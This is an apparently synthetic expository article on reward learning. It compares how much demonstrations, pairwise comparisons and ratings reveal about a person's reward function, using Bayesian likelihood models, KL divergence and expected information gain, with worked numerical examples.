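# How much demonstrations, pairwise preferences and scalar ratings reveal about human values

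## What a demonstration, a comparison and a rating each tell a learner

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from evidence they supply. The system records what it infers as a reward function, which gives each outcome or course of action a number for how much the person values it. This function represents the person's values only as far as such numbers can capture them. Three kinds of evidence are common. In a demonstration, the person performs the behaviour. In a comparison, they say which of two options is better, and in a rating, they score a single option. A feedback channel is one of these kinds of answer together with the probability of each answer under each reward function. The probabilities matter as much as the answers, because an answer is evidence about rewards only once someone has specified how answers depend on rewards.

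Researchers agree on most of the mathematics but disagree about how reliable people are when giving each type of feedback, how much damage a wrong model of the human does, and whether the type of feedback or the learning algorithm limits what a system can learn.

### Why a learner infers the reward function

Writing a reward function by hand is difficult because most tasks involve competing considerations, and it is hard to state in advance how to weight them. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes a robot arm that must move efficiently while keeping suitable distances from a person and from a table. If the designer raises the weight on efficiency to smooth the movement in one setting, the arm may pass too close to the person in another. In the paper's case study, equal weights on the three considerations produced the right movement in two training environments,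 but so did many other weightings, which produced very different paths in two new environments.

Small errors in a hand-written reward function can lead to unsafe behaviour, even when the environment is well understood (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026, *MAVRL*). Learning the reward function from data also works for tasks where writing one by hand is infeasible (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*).

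The robot arm also illustrates a difficulty that inference does not remove. Several reward functions can fit the same evidence, and a learner that commits to one of them too early may carry the wrong one into a new situation. The usual remedy is to keep every candidate, or hypothesis, that is still possible and to attach a probability to each. Bayes' rule then says how an answer changes the probabilities:

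P(r | answer) = P(answer | r) × P(r) / P(answer)

Here r is a hypothesis, P(r) is its probability before the answer (the prior), and P(r | answer) is its probability afterwards (the posterior). The likelihood, P(answer | r), comes from the feedback channel.

For example, suppose a bag holds two coins that look alike, one fair and the other weighted to land heads three times in four. Someone draws a coin blindly and tosses it. Before the toss, each coin has probability ½ of being the one drawn. If it lands heads, multiplying each probability by that coin's chance of heads gives ½ × ¾ = 0.375 for the weighted coin and ½ × ½ = 0.25 for the fair one. Dividing each by their sum gives posterior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Tails would have lowered the weighted coin's probability to one third. Whichever probabilities result are the starting point for a second toss.

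Baur and colleagues treat demonstrations, comparisons and ratings as separate observations of one hidden reward function, so the same procedure handles all three. If the answers are independent given the reward function, the learner multiplies their likelihoods. With only a few hypotheses, the calculation can be done by hand. When the reward function is a neural network, summing over all hypotheses is infeasible, so practical systems approximate the posterior or keep only the reward function that makes the observed answers most probable.

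### Three observation models

For demonstrations, the standard likelihood is the Boltzmann model. Let C be the set of everything the person could have done, and let c be what the person did. Then

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), with the sum running over every c′ in C.

The higher an option's reward, the more likely the person is to choose it, and its odds against any other option grow exponentially with its reward. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, the person chooses at random. As β goes to infinity, all the probability moves to the best option, and the demonstration becomes a set of hard constraints requiring the chosen behaviour to have at least as much reward as every alternative.

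Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form from Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose all we know about a person is that their choices fall short of the best available reward by some amount ε on average. Of the many probability distributions with that average shortfall, the Boltzmann distribution has the greatest entropy, which justifies using it as the model that adds no further assumptions about the person. Each ε corresponds to exactly one β. For example, if two options have rewards that differ by 1 and a person picks the worse one a tenth of the time, ε is 0.1 and β is ln 9, or about 2.2. The derivation gives no reason, however, to think that people's actual errors follow this distribution.

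Where chance plays a part, a demonstrator cannot choose a whole course of behaviour in advance. A driver's moves, for example, depend on what other traffic has done. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, therefore apply the Boltzmann formula to one action at a time, using each action's expected future reward instead of the reward of a complete course of behaviour. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses an action-by-action Boltzmann likelihood and calls it the standard model.

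Comparisons have a likelihood of their own, the Bradley–Terry model. For two options a and b,

P(a preferred to b | r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r(a) − r(b)))).

The probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards. When the rewards are equal, the person is equally likely to choose either option. With β = 2, the person chooses the better option 88% of the time when the gap is 1, but only 60% of the time when it is 0.2. Errors are therefore more common when the rewards are close. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) divides the gap by a noise parameter instead of multiplying it by β, so a large value of that parameter means an unreliable person.

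β and the reward gap appear only as a product. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so a learner that does not know β cannot tell a careless person with strong preferences from a careful person with weak ones. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) raises the same ambiguity about individual pairs, where answers that split nearly 50–50 may mean that the options are close in reward or that the person was paying little attention.

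For ratings the simplest model, and the one that Shah and colleagues use, is the true reward plus an error:

y = r(a) + e, where e follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

If an option is worth 0.8 and its ratings have a standard deviation (σ) of 0.2, about two thirds of the ratings will fall between 0.6 and 1.0. Unlike demonstrations and comparisons, ratings also reflect the absolute level of reward. If every reward increased by 5, the person's demonstrations and comparisons would stay the same, but every rating would rise by 5.

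This model assumes that the person's scale has the same zero and unit as the reward function, that the errors average to zero, and that scores can go as high as needed. Real rating forms usually have a top mark, and *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) notes that the best items can all receive it, so their scores no longer distinguish between them. For this kind of form, Baur and colleagues replace the reward-plus-noise model with one in which the person has a noisy impression of quality and reports which of several bands it falls into. The bands need not be equally wide. Such a rating gives the learner the order of the items and a rough position for each, but it doesn't measure the gaps between them as a rating in the Gaussian model does. The choice of model therefore affects how informative a rating is.

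### Demonstrations and comparisons as one model

The formula for comparisons is a special case of the formula for demonstrations. If the set C contains only a and b, the Boltzmann sum has two terms, and dividing through by exp(β r(a)) yields the Bradley–Terry formula. Jeon and colleagues built a general account of feedback on this observation. They call human behaviour a reward-rational choice if one can describe it as an approximately reward-maximising choice from some set of options. The description requires a choice set and what they call a grounding function, which translates each option into robot behaviour so that the reward function can apply to it.

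For demonstrations and comparisons the grounding is trivial, because the options are already courses of behaviour. With other signals, the options must first be mapped to behaviour. For example, a person who can switch a robot off chooses between pressing the button and leaving it alone. Leaving it alone means the robot follows its planned path, and pressing it means the robot follows that path up to that moment and then stands still. The press can then be treated as an ordinary comparison in favour of standing still.

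Demonstrations and comparisons thus differ only in the choice set. Jeon and colleagues illustrate the effect of this difference with a small grid that a robot must cross to reach a goal, with a rug in the way. Someone who prefers a path around the rug to one over it rules out the reward functions that favour walking on the rug. Both paths end at the goal, so the comparison doesn't show whether the goal is worth reaching. Someone who demonstrates a path around the rug has implicitly turned down every other path, including those that never reach the goal, so the demonstration also rules out the reward functions on which the goal is bad.

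A demonstration is a choice from a larger set of options than a comparison, but the learner has to guess which options the person had in mind or could carry out. In a comparison, the learner knows the options because it displays both of them. If a person giving a demonstration never noticed a shortcut, or could not have steered well enough to take it, the learner will wrongly infer that they rejected it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) points out another limitation, which is that a demonstration ranks behaviour only against alternatives from the same starting point, whereas a comparison can pair any two courses of behaviour.

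Demonstrations and comparisons can follow the same formula with different values of β. Suppose β is 5 and each option is worth either 1 or 0. In a comparison between one of each, the person picks the better option more than 99% of the time. If a demonstration instead means choosing from one option worth 1 and ninety-nine worth 0, the chance of picking the good one at the same β falls to 60%, because the small chances of picking each of the others add up. A person who finds the best of a hundred options as reliably as the better of two therefore has a higher β for demonstrations than for comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues observe that earlier work usually fixed β at one value for every type of feedback, an assumption that affects which channel appears more informative.

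Ratings fit the scheme less directly, because a person who reports a number is not choosing the option with the most reward. The closest signal in Jeon and colleagues' survey is a reward or punishment of +1 or −1. They interpret it as a comparison between what the robot did and what the person had expected it to do, citing experiments in which people gave rewards relative to their expectations. *The Benefits of Diversity* similarly treats each rating as a comparison with a fictive item. The Gaussian model instead treats ratings as direct, noisy measurements.

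### KL divergence and expected information gain

To compare channels, one needs a measure of how much an answer tells the learner. Return to the two coins and suppose that the weighted one is on the table. Each time it lands heads, the odds in its favour rise by a factor of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. Each tails halves them. Logarithms turn these factors into sums, so heads adds ln 1.5 = 0.405 and tails subtracts ln 2 = 0.693. Since heads comes up three times in four, the average change per toss is

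0.75 × 0.405 − 0.25 × 0.693 = 0.131.

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951. It is the average evidence that one answer gives for the true hypothesis over a rival. For finitely many possible answers, the integral in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback–Leibler information* reduces to a sum:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) ln (P(y) / Q(y)),

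where P gives the probability of each answer y under the true hypothesis and Q gives it under the rival. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and with base-2 logarithms it is the bit. One bit is 0.693 nats.

The KL divergence is zero only if the two hypotheses give every answer the same probability. Otherwise it is positive, and the larger it is, the fewer answers the learner needs to distinguish them. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3 nats, so a learner who starts with even odds needs roughly 23 tosses of the weighted coin on average to reach them. The divergence also depends on which coin is being tossed. The fair coin gives an average of 0.144 nats of evidence per toss against the weighted one, slightly more than the weighted coin gives against the fair one. The difference is much larger with a two-headed coin. Each toss of it gives only 0.693 nats of evidence against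 a fair coin, but a single tails from a fair coin rules out the two-headed one, so the divergence in that direction is infinite. If people answered without error, a single answer could likewise rule out a hypothesis for good. A person with a finite β never gives the learner that certainty, because every answer remains possible under every hypothesis.

The KL divergence concerns one pair of hypotheses and presupposes that one of them is true. Before asking a question, a learner does not know which hypothesis is true and may have many of them in play. Expected information gain deals with this by averaging over what the answer might turn out to be:

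EIG = Σ P(y) × KL(P(r | y) ‖ P(r)).

The learner calculates how far each possible answer would move its beliefs from prior to posterior, and weights each result by the probability of that answer. Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* introduced this measure, which draws on Claude Shannon's information theory, for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. Ghosal et al. and Jeon et al. both use it to choose which question to ask a person next.

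For the coins, heads has an overall probability of 0.625 and moves the learner from 50–50 to 60–40, a gain of 0.029 bits. Tails has a probability of 0.375 and moves the learner from 50–50 to one third against two thirds, a gain of 0.082 bits. The weighted average is 0.049 bits. Identifying which of the two equally likely coins it has requires 1 bit, so the learner can expect the first toss to supply about a twentieth of the information it needs. No question can yield more bits than the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers, so a comparison, which has two possible answers, yields at most one bit, however well the learner chooses the pair.

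### What unlimited answers can settle, and how fast

Suppose the bag held a third coin, painted red on the inside but otherwise identical to the fair one. No number of tosses would tell those two apart. If the third coin instead landed heads 51% of the time, enough tosses would distinguish it from the fair one. But each toss would supply only about 0.0002 nats, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take some 15,000 tosses, more than a learner could realistically collect.

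Skalse and colleagues study what a learner could infer from unlimited data. They treat a channel as a function from reward functions to data, and group together reward functions that would produce exactly the same data. The learner can identify the right group but not which reward function in it is correct. In the previous section's terms, the KL divergence between members of a group is zero for every question the channel allows.

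Whether a learner needs to tell apart reward functions that fit its data equally well depends on how it will use the one it learns. If they all recommend the same action and the learner only has to act, it loses nothing by confusing them. The difference can matter when the use changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that a learned reward function which is adequate in one environment may not be guaranteed to be adequate in another where actions have different effects.

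They deliberately leave out how quickly answers arrive at the right group, and name the amount of information in finite data sets as a problem for future work. KL divergence and expected information gain address that problem, but they require numbers that the theory of unlimited data can often do without, above all β and σ. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, the information in one comparison between two options close in reward grows with the square of β, so a person half as reliable has to answer about four times as many questions. In the Gaussian rating model, if two hypotheses assign an option the rewards r and r′, one rating separates them by (r − r′)² / 2σ² nats, so doubling the noise also quadruples the number of ratings required. We therefore can't say that one channel reveals more than another without also saying how noisy people are in each.

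### The running example

In a small example, we can calculate exactly how much each channel reveals. A person has three options, A, B and C. The learner knows that one of four reward functions is correct and initially gives each a probability of ¼.

| Hypothesis | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| H2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| H3 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| H4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

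Four equally likely possibilities amount to log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty, or 1.386 nats. That is everything there is to learn.

H1, H2 and H3 assign different rewards but all rank A first. H4 ranks B first, although its rewards are otherwise close to those of H1. The difference between H1 and H3 matters once A is unavailable, because the person then wants B under H1 and C under H3.

H1 and H2 rank the three options in the same order and disagree only about how good B is. This difference doesn't matter to a learner that only has to hand over the best available option, but it matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the learner must choose between delivering B for certain and tossing a fair coin that yields A on heads and C on tails. The toss is worth 0.5 on average under both hypotheses. Under H1, B is worth 0.8, so the learner should deliver it. Under H2, B is worth only 0.2, so the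 learner should toss the coin.

In this example, a person gives a demonstration by choosing among all three options, which stand in for the far larger set a real demonstrator faces. In a comparison, the person chooses between two options that the learner selected, and in a rating, the person scores one option. All the rewards lie between 0 and 1, which fixes the units of β and σ. At β = 5, for example, a person prefers an option worth 1 to one worth 0.8 about 73% of the time.

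## The case for demonstrations

Demonstrations may reveal more about human values than pairwise comparisons because a demonstrator chooses from more behaviours. Each behaviour they reject may be evidence against some reward functions, and a person answering a comparison rejects only one.

### How much one demonstration can rule out

A demonstration chosen from 1,024 routes could yield ten bits of information, while a comparison yields at most one. Suppose a delivery robot has 1,024 routes and the learner has 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, each with a different best route. A person who drives the robot along the best route without error rules out all but one hypothesis. Error-free comparisons would take at least ten questions on average, and ten would be enough only if the learner could always find a pair of routes that splits the remaining hypotheses in half.

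A demonstrator finds good options for the learner. Jeon and colleagues point out that a learner can exploit a choice set far too large to list, because the person searches through it. A learner that asks for comparisons has to produce the options itself. In one experiment in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, a simulated agent crossed grids containing lava. Two randomly chosen paths rarely differed in whether they touched the lava, so many comparisons gave no information about the part of the reward function that mattered most. In 2019, researchers at the Stanford AI Lab described a system that searched for informative pairs of robot-arm movements instead of picking them at random. It took about 45 seconds to generate each pair, and sometimes both movements were so far from what the person wanted that choosing between them was hard. The researchers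 judged demonstrations to be more informative than comparisons but less accurate.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* also measures the advantage in a small grid where the reward function has two unknown weights. An error-free comparison rules out every combination of weights on one side of a line. An error-free demonstration does this with many lines at once, because at each step the person preferred their action to every other action available. After five answers of each kind, demonstrations had left the smallest set of possible weights. But demonstrations eventually stopped ruling out any more, and with unlimited answers comparisons left a smaller set than demonstrations did.

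### What a perfect demonstrator cannot show

Suppose a person always performs the best option, and only one option is best. Under any hypothesis, the probability of that hypothesis's best option is 1 and the probability of everything else is 0. Now take two hypotheses that assign different rewards but agree on which option is best. They are argmax-coincident, "argmax" being the mathematical term for the option at which a function reaches its highest value. Both give the person's actual choice a probability of 1, so the sum for the KL divergence has a single term:

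KL = 1 × ln(1/1) = 0.

Each demonstration provides zero evidence for one hypothesis over the other. Evidence from independent answers adds up, so a thousand demonstrations also provide zero, and the learner's odds between the two hypotheses don't change.

In the running example, a perfect demonstrator picks A under H1, H2 and H3, and B under H4. If the person picks B, which has a probability of ¼, the learner knows that H4 is correct and has gained the full 2 bits. If the person picks A, three equally likely hypotheses remain, and the gain is log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. The expected gain is

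¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0.415 = 0.81 bits.

A second demonstration adds nothing, whichever option the person picked. On average 1.19 of the 2 bits stay out of reach.

A choice among three options can yield at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. This one yields much less because most of the hypotheses agree about the best option and none of them ranks C first. The delivery robot was a favourable case because each hypothesis had a different best route. A larger choice set raises the maximum information a demonstration can provide, but the amount it does provide depends on how much the hypotheses disagree about which option is best.

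Longer tasks can leave more unknown about what a person values. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the inference of rewards from behaviour. The post *Data for IRL* gives an example in which the learner sees only part of a path. The reward could be in any of six places, because the visible part would belong to an optimal path in each case.

### Mistakes as evidence

People's mistakes can distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same behaviour from someone who never errs. Suppose H1 is true and B is worth 0.8, whereas under H2 it would be worth 0.2. Someone who is occasionally careless will pick B by mistake more often under H1, because B is then nearly as good as A.

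In the Boltzmann model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of β times its reward. At β = 5, these exponentials under H1 are e⁵ = 148.4 for A, e⁴ = 54.6 for B and e⁰ = 1 for C. They sum to 204.0, so the person picks A 72.7% of the time, B 26.8% and C 0.5%. Under H2, the exponential for B drops to e¹ = 2.7 and the sum to 152.1, so the person picks A 97.6% of the time, B 1.8% and C 0.7%.

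Each time the person picks B, the odds in favour of H1 rise by a factor of 15, or 2.71 nats. Each time they pick A or C, the odds fall by a quarter, or 0.293 nats. (The figure is the same for A and C because the hypotheses agree about the rewards of both.) Weighting these by how often each choice occurs under H1 gives

0.268 × 2.707 − 0.732 × 0.293 = 0.51 nats.

The same steps for other values of β give the following table.

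| β | Chance of B under H1 | Chance of B under H2 | Evidence for H1 if the person picks B (nats) | Evidence if they pick A or C (nats) | Average evidence, or KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3744 | 0.2473 | 0.4150 | −0.1851 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.2676 | 0.0179 | 2.7066 | −0.2934 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.000045 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 30.0 | −0.000045 | 0.0013 |

At β = 1, the person chooses so erratically that they often pick B under either hypothesis, and the learner needs about 76 demonstrations on average to reach odds of 20 to 1. At β = 5, it needs about six. The divergence peaks at roughly 0.62 nats near β = 8, then falls towards zero because a more careful person makes fewer of the mistakes that help the learner tell the hypotheses apart.

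The average for β = 50 is also less useful than it looks, because almost all of it comes from the roughly one demonstration in 22,000 in which the person slips and picks B. That slip supplies 30 nats and all but proves H1. Until it happens, the learner knows almost nothing more than at the start, and for practical purposes a person this reliable is a perfect demonstrator.

The learner gains less at first from a demonstrator who makes mistakes. Across all four hypotheses, one demonstration at β = 5 has an expected information gain of 0.45 bits, compared with 0.81 bits from a perfect demonstrator. The expected total rises to 0.74 bits after two demonstrations and 0.94 after three. From the third demonstration on, the learner expects to have learned more from the demonstrator who errs, because the perfect demonstrator's total stays at 0.81 bits. With enough demonstrations that include mistakes,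 the learner can approach the full 2 bits.

All of this depends on mistakes following the Boltzmann formula, in which the chance of a mistake depends on how much reward the person gives up by making it. A learner that correctly assumes this formula can eventually tell H1 from H2 without knowing β, because the ratio of the log-odds of A against B to the log-odds of A against C is 0.2 under H1 and 0.8 under H2, whatever β is. If people make mistakes for other reasons, such as an awkward joystick, their mistakes reveal little about the value of what they ended up doing, and a learner that misreads them can reach badly wrong conclusions about what they value.

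### Biased demonstrators

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked whether systematic biases, as well as random error, could make behaviour more informative. They simulated decision makers, because nobody can recruit people with one chosen bias and a known reward function. The Bellman equation defines the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, under the best available action. The researchers altered one part of this equation at a time to produce eight kinds of imperfect decision maker. Some were noisy in the Boltzmann sense, some were short-sighted, and others overestimated their luck or their control over events.

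The learner in these simulations always knew which bias the person had and how strong it was. In 20 small random environments with 64 candidate reward functions, seven of the eight kinds of bias had at least one setting at which the learner, given enough data, inferred the reward better than it could from a perfectly rational person. The exception was a bias modelled on prospect theory, in which people respond less than proportionally to large rewards and may weigh losses more heavily than gains. Lengthening the demonstrations to 30 steps widened the advantage, but extreme biases often made inference worse.

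In one of their grid environments, a large reward lies beyond a hole in the ice, and a smaller prize that may be worthless lies closer. A rational person takes the detour to the large reward in either case, so their path reveals nothing about the small prize. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes for the small prize only when it has some value, so their path reveals whether it does.

In a driving simulation, a driver that planned fewer steps ahead similarly drove worse but revealed more about its preferences. The car had to merge between two slower vehicles, and the learner had to infer which of four weights the driver placed on speed. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, it merged in much the same way under all four weights, and the learner gained only 0.004 of a possible 1.386 nats of information. When it planned three steps ahead, a driver that placed enough weight on speed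 left the road to overtake the car in front, and the learner gained 0.696 nats, about half the maximum.

Chan and colleagues also prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large. In their simplest case, a person chooses repeatedly between an action worth 0 and one worth an unknown positive whole number. A rational person always takes the second, so their behaviour carries no information about the number. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it with a probability that is different for every number, so someone who knew that probability exactly could work out the number.

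That proof concerns the person's exact probabilities of choosing each action, which a learner could discover only from unlimited demonstrations. With β = 1, the person errs about once in 22,000 choices if the number is 10 and once in 60,000 if it is 11. A learner would have to observe the person for a very long time to tell those apart. The simulations used demonstrations of at most 30 steps, so they are better evidence that the effect could matter in practice, although they involved no real people. Their results also depend on the learner having a good model of the bias. When the learner treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations.

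### What unlimited demonstrations leave open

Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which reward functions remain possible after unlimited demonstrations from either a perfect or a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. They consider multi-step tasks, where a person's policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

A perfect demonstrator shows the learner only which actions are optimal in each state. Every reward function with the same optimal actions fits equally well, even if the person shows all the optimal actions wherever there are ties. Very many reward functions fit, because the demonstrator avoids a suboptimal action whether it is slightly worse than the best one or disastrous. If the learner sees only the states the person visits, even more fit, because rewards in the other states can take almost any value that would not tempt the person to go there.

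A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with a known β leaves two kinds of ambiguity about the reward. The first, potential shaping, moves reward from one step to another without changing what any course of behaviour gains over its alternatives. For example, if rewards shrink by a factor of 0.9 with each step of delay, we could add 1.8 to the reward for every step into a hallway and subtract 2 from the reward for every step out. For someone who walks straight through, these changes cancel, because the 2 comes one step later and so counts as 1.8. The second kind involves chance. If an action can lead to several outcomes, raising the reward of some and lowering the reward of others doesn't change the demonstrator's behaviour as long as the average stays the same.

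The options in the running example involve a single step and no chance, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator leaves only one ambiguity, a constant added to every reward. No two of the four hypotheses differ only by a constant, so unlimited demonstrations at any finite β above zero would identify the right one, consistent with the calculations above.

Both results assume that the person already knows how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still learning how, such as a new subscriber to a film service who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. It first assumes only that the person has "no regret", meaning that the average reward they lose by not always taking the best action shrinks to zero over time.

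Under this assumption, an observer can identify good actions simply by predicting that whatever the person did last is best. The observer's total loss from following those predictions exceeds the person's own loss by at most a constant. But no method can guarantee learning the rest of the reward function. Two reward functions over three actions are enough to prove this. One gives each action ⅓, and the other gives 1 to the first action and 0 to the others. A person who always takes the first action has no regret under either function. The observer sees the same behaviour in both cases, so its estimate must stay wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of them, however long it watches.

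This is a worst case. The person in the proof never experiments, and someone who did might reveal more, but the no-regret assumption does not require experimentation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues obtain a better guarantee for a person who chooses by the Boltzmann rule and whose own estimates of the rewards approach the truth. The observer counts how often the person takes each action and estimates the rewards from the logarithms of those frequencies. Once the person has tried every action, the observer's average error shrinks as observations accumulate. The guarantee weakens as the rarest action becomes rarer, the same difficulty that appeared at β = 50.

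### When the options change

A defender of demonstrations can reply that this ambiguity is harmless if the same action is best under all the remaining reward functions. Skalse and colleagues agree, provided that the learner has to find an optimal policy in the same environment where the person gave the demonstrations. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) accept that a system meant only to imitate someone need not recover that person's true preferences, but they regard accuracy as crucial when the aim is to learn what the person wants.

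The reply works for the running example as it stands. After a perfect demonstrator chooses A, the learner cannot tell H1, H2 and H3 apart, but it can provide A and get the full reward of 1 under each of them.

If A is removed, the learner still gives each of these three hypotheses a probability of one third. It values B at (0.8 + 0.2 + 0)/3 = 0.33 and C at (0 + 0 + 0.8)/3 = 0.27, so it hands over B. If H3 is true, the person receives B, which is worth nothing to them, when they could have had C, which is worth 0.8. A learner that knew the right hypothesis would give the person 0.6 on average instead of 0.33, and more demonstrations of A would not narrow that gap.

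Chan and colleagues prove in an appendix that a rational person's demonstrations can reveal nothing about a value the learner needs to know. In their construction, one action leads to a prize of unknown value and the other to a penalty of 1, so a rational person always takes the first, regardless of the prize's exact value. The effects of the actions then change, so that the first yields nothing and the second is a gamble between the prize and the penalty. If the chance of winning is 2 in 7, for example, the gamble is worth taking when the prize is worth 3 but not when it is worth 2. Other odds put the dividing line elsewhere, so a learner that has to act well at all odds needs to know the prize's exact value. Demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational person in the original setting would eventually have revealed it.

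Even a person's mistakes do not always show the learner which reward function they have. Suppose a lever opens a door onto either a garden or a street, with equal probability, and nothing else leads to either place. One reward function gives 1 for the garden and 0 for the street, and another gives the reverse. Pulling the lever is worth 0.5 under both, so a person would behave the same way under either, whether perfectly rational or Boltzmann-rational. If someone then repairs the lever so that it always opens onto the garden, pulling it is worth 1 under the first function and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, when rewards can depend on where an action leads, a reward function that fits all the demonstrations perfectly may assign any value to actions whose effects have changed.

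The two proofs differ in what the learner knows beforehand. Chan and colleagues assume it knows everything about the reward function except one number, while Skalse and colleagues allow any reward function. How much the learner can infer about a new setting from a person's mistakes depends on how far it has narrowed down the possible reward functions before it starts watching.

Seeing demonstrations in more than one setting also helps. Suppose a perfect demonstrator who chose A chooses again with A removed. Choosing C would confirm H3, and choosing B would leave H1 and H2. Over both rounds the learner gains an average of 1.5 of the 2 bits, compared with 0.81 from the original setting alone. The learner could separate H1 from H2 by offering the person the earlier choice between B for certain and a coin toss for A or C. It would then have the full 2 bits without the person making any mistakes.

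Some new settings reveal more about a reward function than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* compares two grids that have the same reward function but different layouts. Every reward function consistent with perfect behaviour in the first grid is also consistent with perfect behaviour in the second, but not vice versa. What a learner infers from the first grid therefore also works in the second, but a learner taught only in the second may fail in the first. The paper then tests an algorithm that picks layouts for the constraints they add to the reward function. In one set of grids, it used demonstrations from about four layouts on average, and the learned reward function led to optimal behaviour in layouts the learner had never seen. The same number of demonstrations drawn at random from the available layouts gave clearly worse results. The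 teacher in these experiments made no errors and used its knowledge of the true reward function to decide what to show. A learner that chooses its own settings must do so before it knows which differences between reward functions will matter.

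## The case for pairwise comparisons

Demonstrations show the learner only the behaviour a person chooses, but comparisons let the learner pick both options, including ones that no good demonstrator would ever choose. Someone who steers a robot carefully never shows whether they would mind a scratched table more than a spilled drink, but the robot can ask them to compare the two.

In the running example, one pairwise comparison recovers the value lost by learning only from perfect demonstrations. After the demonstrator chose A, the learner could not tell H1, H2 and H3 apart, and when A became unavailable it averaged 0.33 instead of the 0.6 it would have averaged if it had known the right hypothesis. Suppose it now asks the person to compare B with C. The person prefers B under H1 and H2, and C under H3, so handing over the preferred option is worth 0.8 under H1, 0.2 under H2 and 0.8 under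 H3, an average of 0.6.

Comparisons are also easier for people to give. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, point out that demonstrating a behaviour can take expertise and that some machines are hard to steer, whereas choosing between two movements takes little effort. But each choice provides at most one bit of information, so the learner has to select informative pairs.

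### What error-free comparisons rule out

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* assumes that reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance to the goal and contact with lava, and that the learner has to find the weights from a person's demonstrations or comparisons. The feasible set contains every combination of weights that fits all of them. According to Proposition 1, if the person never errs, the feasible set after unlimited comparisons lies strictly inside the feasible set after unlimited demonstrations and has a smaller volume.

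The first step of the proof is to show that any weights that fit all the comparisons also fit all the demonstrations. A perfect demonstration establishes that the person's trajectory, or course of behaviour, is at least as good as every other trajectory from the same starting point, and each of these facts is also the answer to some comparison. The second step is to show that comparisons rule out some weights that fit every demonstration. These weights get the order of the inferior trajectories wrong, and only comparisons reveal that order. In the running example, when H1 is true, H3 fits every demonstration because it agrees that A is best, but the comparisons rule it out because it reverses the order of B and C.

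The first step requires that the person can compare any two trajectories. If some pairs could not be compared, a demonstration might rule out weights that no available comparison could. The second step requires at least one pair of inferior trajectories whose order does not already follow from the demonstrations. An environment with only two trajectories has no such pair, so demonstrations and comparisons are equally informative there.

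The proof does not cover ties. If a perfect demonstrator takes one route on some days and another on other days, the two routes must have exactly equal reward. The paper defines the comparison data to include only strict preferences, so the data omit this equality, and the demonstrations could then rule out weights that the comparisons allow. Letting people answer "equally good" would repair the result.

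Two further propositions show that comparisons have the same advantage over corrections and emergency stops. A correction compares the robot's path with an improved one from the same starting point, so corrections never rank paths that start in different places. An emergency stop compares continuing along a path with halting partway, so it gives information only about features on that path.

All three results concern unlimited answers, and demonstrations were ahead after five. The paper's appendix shows the change in one small grid. A single demonstration left only a narrow range of weights, and later ones changed little. Comparisons started with a wide range and reached a similar width after 15 to 20 answers. However, the pairs were chosen at random, which loses much of the advantage of using comparisons. In the lava grids, even emergency stops taught the learner more than random comparisons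 did, because the stops clustered just before the robot would have entered the lava.

Pairwise comparisons cannot show how a person values each of two features that always vary together, however carefully the pairs are chosen. If every path that crosses a metre of carpet also crosses a metre of tile, no comparison between paths can show which surface the person dislikes. The paper proves that even unlimited feedback of every kind from one environment can leave this sort of ambiguity, and that feedback from another environment can reduce it.

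### Hypotheses that rank the options alike

Error-free comparisons among a fixed set of options reveal their order and nothing more. In the running example there are three possible pairs. Comparing A with B separates H4 from the other hypotheses, and comparing B with C separates H3. Comparing A with C reveals nothing, since A is better under all four. With probability ½ the right hypothesis is H3 or H4, and the learner identifies it and gains the full 2 bits. Otherwise H1 and H2 remain, and it has gained 1 bit. The expected total is

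½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 bits,

compared with 0.81 bits from a perfect demonstrator.

A, B and C have the same order under H1 and H2, so a person who never errs would answer every comparison of them the same way under either hypothesis. Repeating the questions therefore doesn't help tell the two hypotheses apart.

The learner can get the missing half bit by asking the person to choose, as before, between B for certain and a fair coin toss for A or C. The person prefers B under H1 and the toss under H2.

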